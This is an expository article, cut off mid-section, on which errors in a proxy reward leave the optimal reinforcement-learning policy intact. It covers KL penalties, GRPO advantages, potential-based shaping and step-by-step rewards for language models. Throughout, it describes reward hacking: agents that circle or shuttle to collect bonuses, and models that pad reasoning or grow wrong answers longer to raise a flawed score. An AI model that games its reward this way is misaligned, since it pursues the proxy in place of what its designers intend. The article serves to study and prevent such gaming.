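# Which errors in a proxy reward preserve the optimal policy in reinforcement learning

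## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what it means to preserve the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by rewarding what it does. The system, or agent, observes the current state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Engineers use these methods to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

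The reward is supposed to express what the designer wants, but it usually does so imperfectly. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so designers train on a substitute that a program or a network can compute, and the substitute will be wrong about some behaviour. Some of these errors leave the optimal policy unchanged, others change it, and a few make training faster.

### States, actions and the value of a policy

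The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If a run through the process yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy's expected reward, also called its value, is its average return over the runs it might produce. An optimal policy has the highest expected reward, and a policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls below that maximum.

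Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and it makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

A language model is a simplified case of this picture. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token could count as an action. Most work on training language models, including *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), instead treats the prompt as the only state and the whole answer as the only action. The probability of an answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This one-step problem is known in statistics as a contextual bandit. Liu,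 Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it treats prompts as independent, so an answer does not affect which prompt comes next. With only one step there is nothing to discount, and the expected reward is the average score of the model's answers.

The simplification suits a maths question, where any reasoning the model writes out counts as part of the answer, but not tasks with several turns. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a game in which a model has four attempts to guess a number and is told after each attempt whether to go higher or lower. Each guess is a separate action that changes the state, so the full sum of rewards matters again.

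### Why training uses a proxy

The true reward scores behaviour exactly as the designer intends. The proxy reward is the one used in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward error" when the two differ on at least one pair of prompt and answer.

Language model training mostly uses three kinds of proxy reward. A reward model is a network trained to score answers, using many choices between pairs of answers, and it has to extrapolate to answers unlike any in its training data. An answer checker compares the final result of a maths problem with the known solution, usually without checking the steps in between, and it can misread an unusual format. Unit tests run a program on a finite list of cases, so a faulty program may pass all of them.

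One training run can combine all three. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained with answer checking for maths, test cases for code and reward models for general requests. The company did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

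### An example with three answers

Suppose there is one prompt, and the model can give only three answers to it.

| Answer | True reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5% |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% |
| Bad | −1 | 45% |

The rewards come from a simulation by Shang and colleagues, and the starting probabilities are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The model's average true reward at the start is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0. The optimal policy always gives the best answer and earns 1, so the starting policy has a regret of 1. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer earns 0.8, so its regret is 0.2.

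A proxy with one error might score the mediocre answer at −1 instead of 0.8 and get the other two right. Whether this proxy preserves the optimal policy depends on which of three questions one has in mind.

### Same best policy, same ordering, same training

Here, a policy that always gives the best answer is optimal under both rewards, because that answer still has the highest score. With one prompt and no other constraint, the proxy can be wildly wrong about every inferior answer without changing the optimal policy, as long as it scores them all below the best one. If the proxy instead tied the mediocre answer with the best one by scoring it at 1, always giving the best answer would still maximise the proxy, but so would always giving the mediocre one, and training could settle on either. The safe condition is that every policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the true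 reward.

A stricter requirement is that the proxy preserve the whole policy ordering, meaning the ranking of all policies by expected reward. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards equivalent on a set of policies when they produce the same ranking of that set. The error in the example does not preserve the ordering. Always giving the mediocre answer earns a true reward of 0.8, against 0 for the starting policy. Under the proxy it earns −1, and the starting policy earns 0.05 − 0.5 − 0.45 = −0.9. Moving from "always mediocre" back to the starting policy therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.8.

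Skalse and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on large networks is poorly understood and commonly ends short of the optimum, so a guarantee about the optimal policy alone gives little information about the policy that training produces. They therefore call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. The example is hackable by this definition, even though the proxy preserves its optimal policy. The definition is deliberately cautious, since it applies whether or not any real training run would make such a switch.

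Whether training reaches the best policy from a given starting model, and how long it takes, depends on the starting probabilities and the algorithm as well as on the two rewards. Dividing every true reward by ten changes neither the best policy nor the ordering of policies, but it makes each step of a simple training method ten times smaller. Shang and colleagues stress that errors can slow training even when they preserve the ordering, and can be harmless or even helpful when they change it. The error in scoring the mediocre answer is one of the helpful ones, because of how training shifts probability.

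### The KL penalty changes what is optimal

So far the objective has been the plain one, to maximise the average reward. Many training runs subtract a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they become less alike. The weight β (beta) sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring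 answer.

This objective has an exact solution. Write p₀(y) for the reference probability of answer y and r(y) for its reward. The optimal policy is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, has a short proof. Substituting the formula for p\* into the definition of the KL divergence shows that, for any policy p, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*, so p\* is the unique optimum. The result is older than language models: Dymetman traces the same formula through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

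For the three answers, with the true reward and the starting model as reference, the formula gives these optimal policies:

| β | Best | Mediocre | Bad | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 78.7% | 11.7% | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 42.5% | 57.5% | about 0% | 0.88 |
| 0.04 | 93.7% | 6.3% | about 0% | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% | 1.00 |

So even with a perfect reward, the penalised optimum sometimes gives a worse answer than the best one. The mediocre answer starts out ten times as likely as the best one, and it remains the more likely of the two until β drops below about 0.087. The two smallest values in the table have been used in practice. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports 0.001, with a reference model that DeepSeek replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. On the reward scale of this example, a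 penalty of 0.001 barely constrains the optimum.

The penalty also makes it much harder for two rewards to share an optimal policy, because that policy now depends on every answer's score and not only on which answer scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards have the same penalised optimum if they differ by a constant for each prompt. The converse follows from taking logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z, so once β and the reference are fixed, the optimal policy determines the reward up to that constant. Fortunately, the constant is also what preference data leave undetermined, since comparisons between two answers to the same prompt carry information only about the difference in their scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

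A similar gap appears in multi-step problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares policies that maximise reward alone with policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal preserves the policy that maximises reward alone. The policy trained with the randomness bonus stays the same only under potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that cancels over an episode, and under shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average reward unchanged.

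In the example of the mis-scored mediocre answer, with β = 0.1, the penalised optimum for the true reward gives the best answer 42.5% of the time, while the one for the proxy gives it almost always. The proxy's optimum earns more true reward (1 against 0.88) but incurs a larger KL penalty, so its true reward minus the penalty is 0.70, below the maximum of 0.79. An error in the proxy can therefore change the penalised optimum and raise its true reward while leaving the unpenalised optimum unchanged. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether the designer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake or only as protection against a bad proxy.

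Ackermann and colleagues observe that the penalty also slows training and limits how much a model can learn, and that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. The objective without the penalty is the relevant one for those runs.

### How training moves the policy

Training moves towards an optimum in small steps, most often with a policy gradient method, because there are too many possible answers to a prompt to compute either optimum directly. The model samples answers, the proxy scores them, and the update raises the probability of answers that score above the current average and lowers the probability of the rest. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average.

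The size of the push is easiest to see in a toy model with one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, where probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Shang and colleagues show that under exact policy gradient training each logit then changes at a rate equal to

probability of the answer × advantage of the answer.

With the true reward in the three-answer example, the average is 0, so the advantages equal the rewards. The best answer gets a push of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, the mediocre answer 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the bad answer 0.45 × (−1) = −0.45. The mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the best one because the model gives it more often. Adding these amounts to the logits in a single step changes the probabilities to 4.8%, 68.7% and 26.4%. The average reward rises from 0 to 0.33, but the best answer becomes slightly less likely, because the mediocre answer's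 logit rose more and the probabilities must sum to one. A much smaller step would have made the best answer slightly more likely. In a real network the answers share parameters, so a push on one also moves others that the network represents in a similar way.

Real training has to estimate the average from samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced, does this without the second large network that the older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs for the purpose. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and computes

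advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It also limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability, and adds any KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. In the example, a typical group might contain one best answer, eight mediocre ones and seven bad ones. Its mean reward is 0.025 and its standard deviation is 0.905, so the advantages are 1.08 for the best answer, 0.86 for each mediocre one and −1.13 for each bad one. The combined advantage of the eight mediocre answers is still more than six times that of the best one. There is also a 44% chance (0.95^16) that a group doesn't contain the best answer at all.

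Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when the answers in a group have nearly equal rewards. In a group of fifteen mediocre answers and one best answer, the best answer's reward is only 0.19 above the mean, but the division turns that into an advantage of 3.87. Some variants, including the one Ackermann and colleagues use, omit the division. In either case, if every answer in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this loss of signal as a weakness of GRPO on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard, and with models whose answers have lost variety. If the mediocre answer in the example reached a probability of 95%, 44% of groups would contain only that answer and contribute no reward signal to the update.

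## Bonuses that cancel over an episode

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives an agent little to learn from, so designers often add bonuses for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, did this with a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the way back.

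Researchers call such additions reward shaping. The proxy reward is the true reward plus the bonus, so the bonus is the reward error. A sensible-looking bonus can change the optimal policy, as the circling bicycle shows, but not if it adds up to the same total whatever the agent does.

### The same mistake in a short corridor

Klassen reduces the problem to four states in a row, A, B, C and D, followed by a goal. Each move between neighbouring states has a reward of −1, the move from D into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. A designer who wants the agent to find the goal sooner adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right between states. The last column of the table shows a different bonus that fixes the problem this causes.

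| Move or route | True reward | With 3 added for moving right | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right (A to B, B to C, C to D) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| D to the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| One move right and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from A to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |

With the simple bonus, moving right and then back earns 1 instead of losing 2. An agent that shuttles ten times before finishing collects 116, and one that shuttles a thousand times collects 1,106, so the agent can always collect more by delaying the goal.

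The repair gives each state a number called its potential. Here the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 for A to D, and 0 for the goal. The bonus for a move is the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Moves to the right still earn an immediate 2, which was the point of the bonus, but moving back left now cancels the bonus from the move right. The last move subtracts the 9 in bonuses that the agent collected on the way, so the straight run is again worth 97.

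### Why the optimal policy survives

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Let Φ be a function that assigns a potential to every state, and for each move from a state s to a state s′ add the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Then the policies that are optimal with the bonus are exactly those that are optimal without it.

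The proof adds up the bonuses along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one by the time it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After N steps the sum is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The optimal policy, the ranking of all policies, and the regret of each policy therefore stay the same, so the shaped reward is not hackable in the sense of the previous section. Klassen also points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

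Going round in a loop can earn a bonus, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in a state with potential −10. If it stays there, it receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, and the discounted total over an endless run is 10. If it moves to a state with potential 0 and remains there, it receives 10 at once and nothing afterwards. The loop earns no more in total than any other behaviour would have earned.

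### Other bonuses fail somewhere, but not everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus that is not a difference of potentials, there is some environment in which it leads to the wrong policy. A designer who knows nothing more about the environment therefore cannot rely on such a bonus to keep the optimal policy, though it may be safe in a particular environment. They set aside multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which is always safe.

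In the corridor with γ = 0.99, an agent in D gets about 49 from shuttling forever with the simple bonus and 100 from entering the goal, so the simple bonus does no harm. If the goal is worth only 40, shuttling is worth more, although entering the goal is still optimal under the true reward. A designer has to know something about the environment to be sure that the simple bonus is safe, whereas the potential-based bonus preserves the optimal policy in both cases.

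If the environment is known, it is possible to say exactly which changes to the reward are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a new reward R₂ has the same set of optimal policies as the original if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

average of [R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(state)

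for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the original reward. The average is over the states that the action might lead to.

The function Ψ gives the value of each state under the new reward, and it can be any function. Choosing Ψ determines the average reward of every optimal action, and every other action can have any lower reward. For example, setting Ψ to zero throughout the corridor allows a reward of 0 for each move towards the goal and any negative reward for each move away. The optimal policy is still to go to the goal, even though the reward of 100 for reaching it is gone.

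This class is much larger than potential-based shaping, but it may not preserve the order of inferior policies. For example, a reward of −10 for turning back at B and −1 for turning back at D keeps the best policy but can rank the others wrongly. Constructing such a reward requires knowing which actions are optimal, which leaves little to learn. The result is more useful for judging an existing reward, though it is slightly stricter than necessary. It requires two equally good actions to remain equally good, but a proxy that favours one of them would still lead to an optimal policy.

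One member of the class requires knowing only the transition probabilities, not the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution, and it moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and has a true reward of 1 in either case. A proxy that gives 10 for the first outcome and −8 for the second has the same average, so the optimal policy stays the same.

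The equivalence depends on the probabilities. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the proxy's average rises to 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 while the true reward stays at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of average rewards, some redistribution that is harmless in one environment produces that pattern in another, at every state and action where the transition probabilities differ. A reward learned in a simulator could therefore work perfectly there but be meaningless on a real robot. Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because its terms cancel along each run, however likely that run is.

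### When something is left over

The proof works only if the last term, γ^N Φ(s_N), vanishes or is the same for every policy. Bahrpeyma notes that a bounded potential is enough in an endless run. Otherwise the potential can grow as fast as discounting shrinks it. In an endless corridor where the potential after n moves forward is 1/γ^n, an agent that always moves forward gets a bonus of zero at each step. An agent that stands still at the start gets γ − 1 at each step, for a discounted total of −1. The bonus therefore favours moving forward, whether or not the true reward does.

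Runs that end are a more common source of trouble. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with a true reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as almost any discount factor in use is.

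Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes this. The shaped rewards in the example are then 0 and 100, as they should be. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last bonus to zero instead, but he explains that this fails because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials, which would not cancel. Klassen's own version of the corridor gives the goal a potential of 9. This is harmless in this case because there is only one goal, so every completed run keeps the same 9.

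A time limit also ends a run. If training stops every run after 200 steps, the agent's last state counts as final and needs a potential of zero on that occasion. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state need another correction. The value of an action, often written Q, is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. Ordinary shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays best. With an action-dependent potential, the reduction is Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0.8 and potentials of 0.5 and 0. Their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent picks the wrong one. It has to add each potential back to the shaped value before choosing.

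Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel when the potential changes during training, as long as the bonus is γΦ(s′), evaluated when the agent arrives at s′, minus Φ(s), evaluated when the agent arrived at s. Each state's potential then enters the sum twice at the same value, with opposite signs.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People who want to help an agent usually have advice such as "go right here", which can be hard to express as a potential. Dynamic potential-based advice, a method published in 2015, was meant to convert any advice into a potential. It learned a potential that depended on the action and changed during training, and its inventors believed this would preserve the optimal policy if the potential started at zero.

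Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that the proof used the initial potential as the amount to add back before choosing an action, when it should have used the current one. Starting the potential at zero therefore makes the correction unnecessary only for the first action. A simpler argument also shows that the method fails, because it trains the potential until the bonus matches the advice on average, so the agent ends up maximising the true reward plus the advice, as the bicycle agent did.

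They tested the method on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that gave 1 for each move away from it. An agent without advice learned the shortest route. The agent with the supposedly safe bonus did not learn it, averaged over 50 runs, and more exploration did not help. Adding back the current potential fixed this, but when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. With good advice, the learned potential becomes more and more negative, so the amount added back is more negative than the amounts used in earlier bonuses, and the advised action looks worse than it is.

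Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent separately learns the value of following the advice, lets that value influence its choice of action at first, and reduces the influence to zero before training ends. In their experiments this agent recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice. The speed results make the method look a little better than it would in practice, because the experimenters removed the advice sooner when they knew it was bad (a decay constant of 5 against 50 on the small grid), and a designer would seldom know that.

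In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried such methods on a much harder problem, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Points in the game are so rare that agents can't score consistently without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, but this novelty bonus can distract them from the score. Policy invariant explicit shaping prevents this by phasing the bonus out, and two other methods subtract every bonus, either after a delay or at the end of the episode. None of the three methods outperformed the novelty bonus alone.

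Forbes and colleagues propose ADOPS, a method that adjusts the novelty bonus only where needed. It estimates each action's value separately for the game's score and for the bonus. If the bonus would make a worse action look as good as the best one, ADOPS lowers it just enough to prevent that. If the bonus would make a best action look worse, ADOPS raises it. Elsewhere the bonus is unchanged, so its total can depend on what the agent does. The total of a difference of potentials can't, but Forbes and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has bonuses whose total does, without changing the optimal policy. ADOPS beat both the unadjusted bonus and the earlier methods on the game, but its guarantee is for exact values, and a real agent has only estimates.

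Bahrpeyma's 2026 review narrows the claims for potentials that change over time. A potential that follows a fixed schedule is safe if the state includes the time, and one that depends on a running summary of experience is safe if the state includes that summary. If the potential depends on the agent's network weights or stored data, the state would have to include those as well. Bahrpeyma argues that a guarantee for that enlarged problem doesn't show that the original task keeps its optimal policies.

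### Why a harmless bonus still changes learning speed

None of these guarantees implies that shaping helps. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011, first published in 2003) shows that, for an agent that learns a table of action values, training with the bonus is equivalent to training without it but with Φ(s) added to the starting values.

One step in the corridor, from A to B, shows why. The shaped agent starts with all values at zero, and the other agent starts with the potentials, 0 for actions in A and 3 for actions in B. The shaped agent receives −1 + 3 = 2 and values B at 0, so it raises its estimate for the move from 0 towards 2. The other agent receives −1 and values B at 3, so it also raises its estimate from 0 towards 2. Wiewiora shows by induction that the two agents always make identical revisions if they have the same experiences.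 Their values for the actions in a state therefore always differ by that state's potential. Because this difference is the same for every action, the agents choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, such as mostly taking the action with the highest value.

The best potential is the true optimal value of each state, because the agent would then have no state values left to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated it for a grid in which each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward the agent would collect on the way there.

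A poor potential can be expensive. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. An agent of this kind tends to repeat whatever has worked tolerably well, since everything untried looks worse. If the starting values are too high, the agent keeps being disappointed and moves on, and in a deterministic environment the time grows only polynomially. (Partial credit for mediocre answers can also slow training, for a different reason.)

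The equivalence is exact when values are stored in a table, but large networks are less predictable. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning in deep networks, although in theory it only shifts every return by the same amount.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

A verifier that marks only the final answer to a maths problem doesn't show which step went wrong. Process rewards also score the intermediate steps. We can apply the theorem by treating the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next reasoning step as the action. The potential can be a separate scoring model's estimate of the probability that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. The following example has no discounting.

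Suppose the estimate for the prompt alone is 0.4, and the model writes two answers of three steps each. The potential is zero once an answer is finished.

| Answer | Potential after each step | Bonus for each step | Total bonus | Total with 1 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct | 0.6, 0.9, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

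The total bonus for both answers is −0.4, which is minus the potential of the prompt. Any other answer to the prompt would get the same total bonus, whatever its length and however inaccurate the scoring model is. The correct answer's total reward therefore remains exactly 1 higher. Because the total bonus is constant for each prompt, it also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged.

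Adding up the raw scores would not give this protection. A wrong answer with five plausible steps scoring 0.8 each would total 4, while a correct answer with three steps scoring 0.9 each would total 3.7, including the reward of 1 for being correct. The model could raise its total further by adding plausible steps, much as the bicycle did by riding more circles.

Forgetting to set the final potential to zero causes a subtler error, because the finished answer's score then stays in the total. Suppose the designer doubles the bonuses, and the scoring model gives 0.9 to a convincing wrong answer and 0.2 to a correct but unusual one. Ignoring the part of the total that both answers share, the wrong answer gets 1.8, while the correct one gets 0.4 plus the reward of 1 for being correct, or 1.4. The final potential must also be zero for answers that reach a length limit.

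The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one in training. If training does not discount but the bonus uses γ = 0.99, each intermediate state reduces the total reward by 1% of its potential. Over 100 steps with potentials around 0.8, the reduction is about 0.8, nearly as much as the reward for a correct answer.

How much a correct bonus helps depends on how the trainer uses it. If ordinary GRPO uses the total as an answer's single reward, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. The bonus then doesn't change any advantage, so scoring the steps doesn't help.

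The bonus has an effect if the trainer credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. The remaining bonuses always add up to minus the current potential, so the credit for a step is the final mark minus the estimated chance of success just before it. In the wrong answer, the three steps get −0.4, −0.7 and −0.2. The second gets the most blame because the estimate dropped from 0.7 to 0.2 there. In the correct answer, the steps get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on which step the model writes next, so on average the update has the same direction as it would without the bonus. A good potential reduces the noise in individual updates, and a bad one increases it.

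Normalising the individual step rewards instead of the totals can break the guarantee. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one with two steps and one with four, each with a total reward of −0.4. The mean reward per step is −0.8/6, or about −0.13. Subtracting that mean from every step gives the short answer a total of −0.13 and the long one 0.13, so training favours long wrong answers. If both answers are correct and total 0.6 each, the mean per step is 0.2, and subtracting it favours the short one. The bonuses still cancel if all the rewards in a group are divided by the same number, but not if the divisor differs between steps.

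Retraining the scoring model is safe if a single version scores every step of every answer in a group, since a new version then only changes the constant for the next group. The bonuses stop cancelling when a trainer reuses stored answers and updates only part of each bonus. Bahrpeyma describes the case in which the old state's potential keeps its recorded value while the new state's potential comes from the latest version. Each intermediate state then adds the difference between its two scores to the total bonus. If the new version scores partial solutions 0.1 higher on average, an answer with 20 intermediate states gains 2, twice the reward for being correct. Recomputing both potentials with the latest version restores the cancellation.

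## Rewards with the wrong scale, offset or spacing

A proxy can rank answers correctly but give them the wrong scores. It may score from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, or exaggerate the gap between a good answer and an excellent one. Whether such an error changes the optimal policy can depend on the objective. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy maximises average reward, but it does change the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

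### Scaling and shifting under the plain objective

Suppose the proxy equals a × true reward + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive. If a model answers each prompt in one step, a policy's expected proxy reward is a × its expected true reward + b. The proxy therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward and has the same optimal policies.

The constant b can differ by prompt. If a reward model scores every answer to a history question 0.3 too high, every policy's average reward rises by the same amount, because the policy doesn't affect which questions it gets.

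If the factor a varies between prompts, the ranking of imperfect policies can change. For example, suppose two prompts are equally common. One policy earns 0.6 on both, and another earns 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second, so their averages are 0.6 and 0.55. If the proxy triples the rewards for the first prompt only, the averages become 1.2 and 1.55. The second policy now ranks higher, although giving the best answer to both prompts is still optimal.

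For a single prompt, no other change preserves the ordering. Any answer y has the same true reward as some mix of the best and worst answers, say one that gives the best answer with probability q. If the proxy preserves the ordering, y and the mix must also tie under the proxy, so

proxy(y) = q × proxy(best) + (1 − q) × proxy(worst).

The proxy scores of the best and worst answers therefore determine all the others, and the proxy always has the form a × true reward + b. This argument comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice between lotteries, and Skalse and colleagues apply it to distributions over whole runs.

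In multi-step problems, a slightly wider range of reward changes preserves the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution.

### A constant for every step

In an endless run, adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. This is potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The equivalence fails if runs can end, because the final state needs a potential of zero. A run that ends early also receives the constant fewer times.

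In the corridor from the previous section, each move has a reward of −1 and entering the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a designer adds 3 to every reward, including the last. From state D, entering the goal is worth 100 under the original rewards and 103 under the new ones. Moving back and forth forever was worth −100, but it now earns 2 per step, for a discounted total of 200, so the agent never finishes. Any constant above about 2.02 has this effect. To fix the problem, the designer would have to add 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 to the last reward instead of 3, because 300 is the discounted total of the 3s the agent would collect by never finishing.

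Adding a negative constant to the reward at every step favors shorter episodes. Suppose giving up takes one step and earns 0, while finishing a task takes ten steps and earns 5 in total. With no discounting, subtracting 1 from each step's reward changes the totals to −1 for giving up and −5 for finishing, so giving up becomes the better choice.

Adding a constant to a language model's reward once per answer doesn't change the optimal policy, but adding it once per token can, because longer answers then earn more. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a bonus of 0.001 per token raises the reward for a wrong answer of 1,500 tokens to 1.5, while a correct answer of 300 tokens gets only 1.3.

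### With a KL penalty, the scale matters

For a fixed β, the penalised optimum stays exactly the same only if the proxy reward differs from the true reward by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues place all rewards that differ in this way in one equivalence class.

A change of scale does move the optimum. The rewards enter its formula only as exp(r(y)/β), so multiplying them by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. For the three-answer example with β = 1, doubling the rewards gives the optimum for β = 0.5:

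| Rewards used | Best | Mediocre | Bad | Average true reward | True reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9.6% | 78.7% | 11.7% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Doubled | 12.7% | 85.2% | 2.1% | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The policy trained on doubled rewards gives better answers on average, but it moves further from the reference model than the designer intended when choosing β. Doubling β would restore the original optimum, so a designer who tunes β by trial and error may correct for a wrong scale without noticing. A single β can't correct for a scale that differs by prompt, because each prompt then has its own effective β.

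The scale of a reward model depends partly on how consistent its annotators are. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preferences, takes the probability that an annotator chooses one answer over another to be 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in their rewards. The best and mediocre answers differ by 0.2, so under this model annotators should choose the best one 55% of the time. If they are more consistent and choose it 60% of the time, the reward model learns a difference of about 0.4. If their greater consistency doubles the other differences too, it learns the doubled rewards in the table.

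Some inconsistency in annotators' choices is useful, because how often they make mistakes helps show how large the gaps between the answers' rewards are. Annotators who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the answers, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

### Right order, wrong gaps

Consider three answers with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a proxy that scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. The order is right, so always giving the top answer remains optimal under the plain objective. Mixed policies can still change places:

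| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Worst answer 60% of the time, best answer 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

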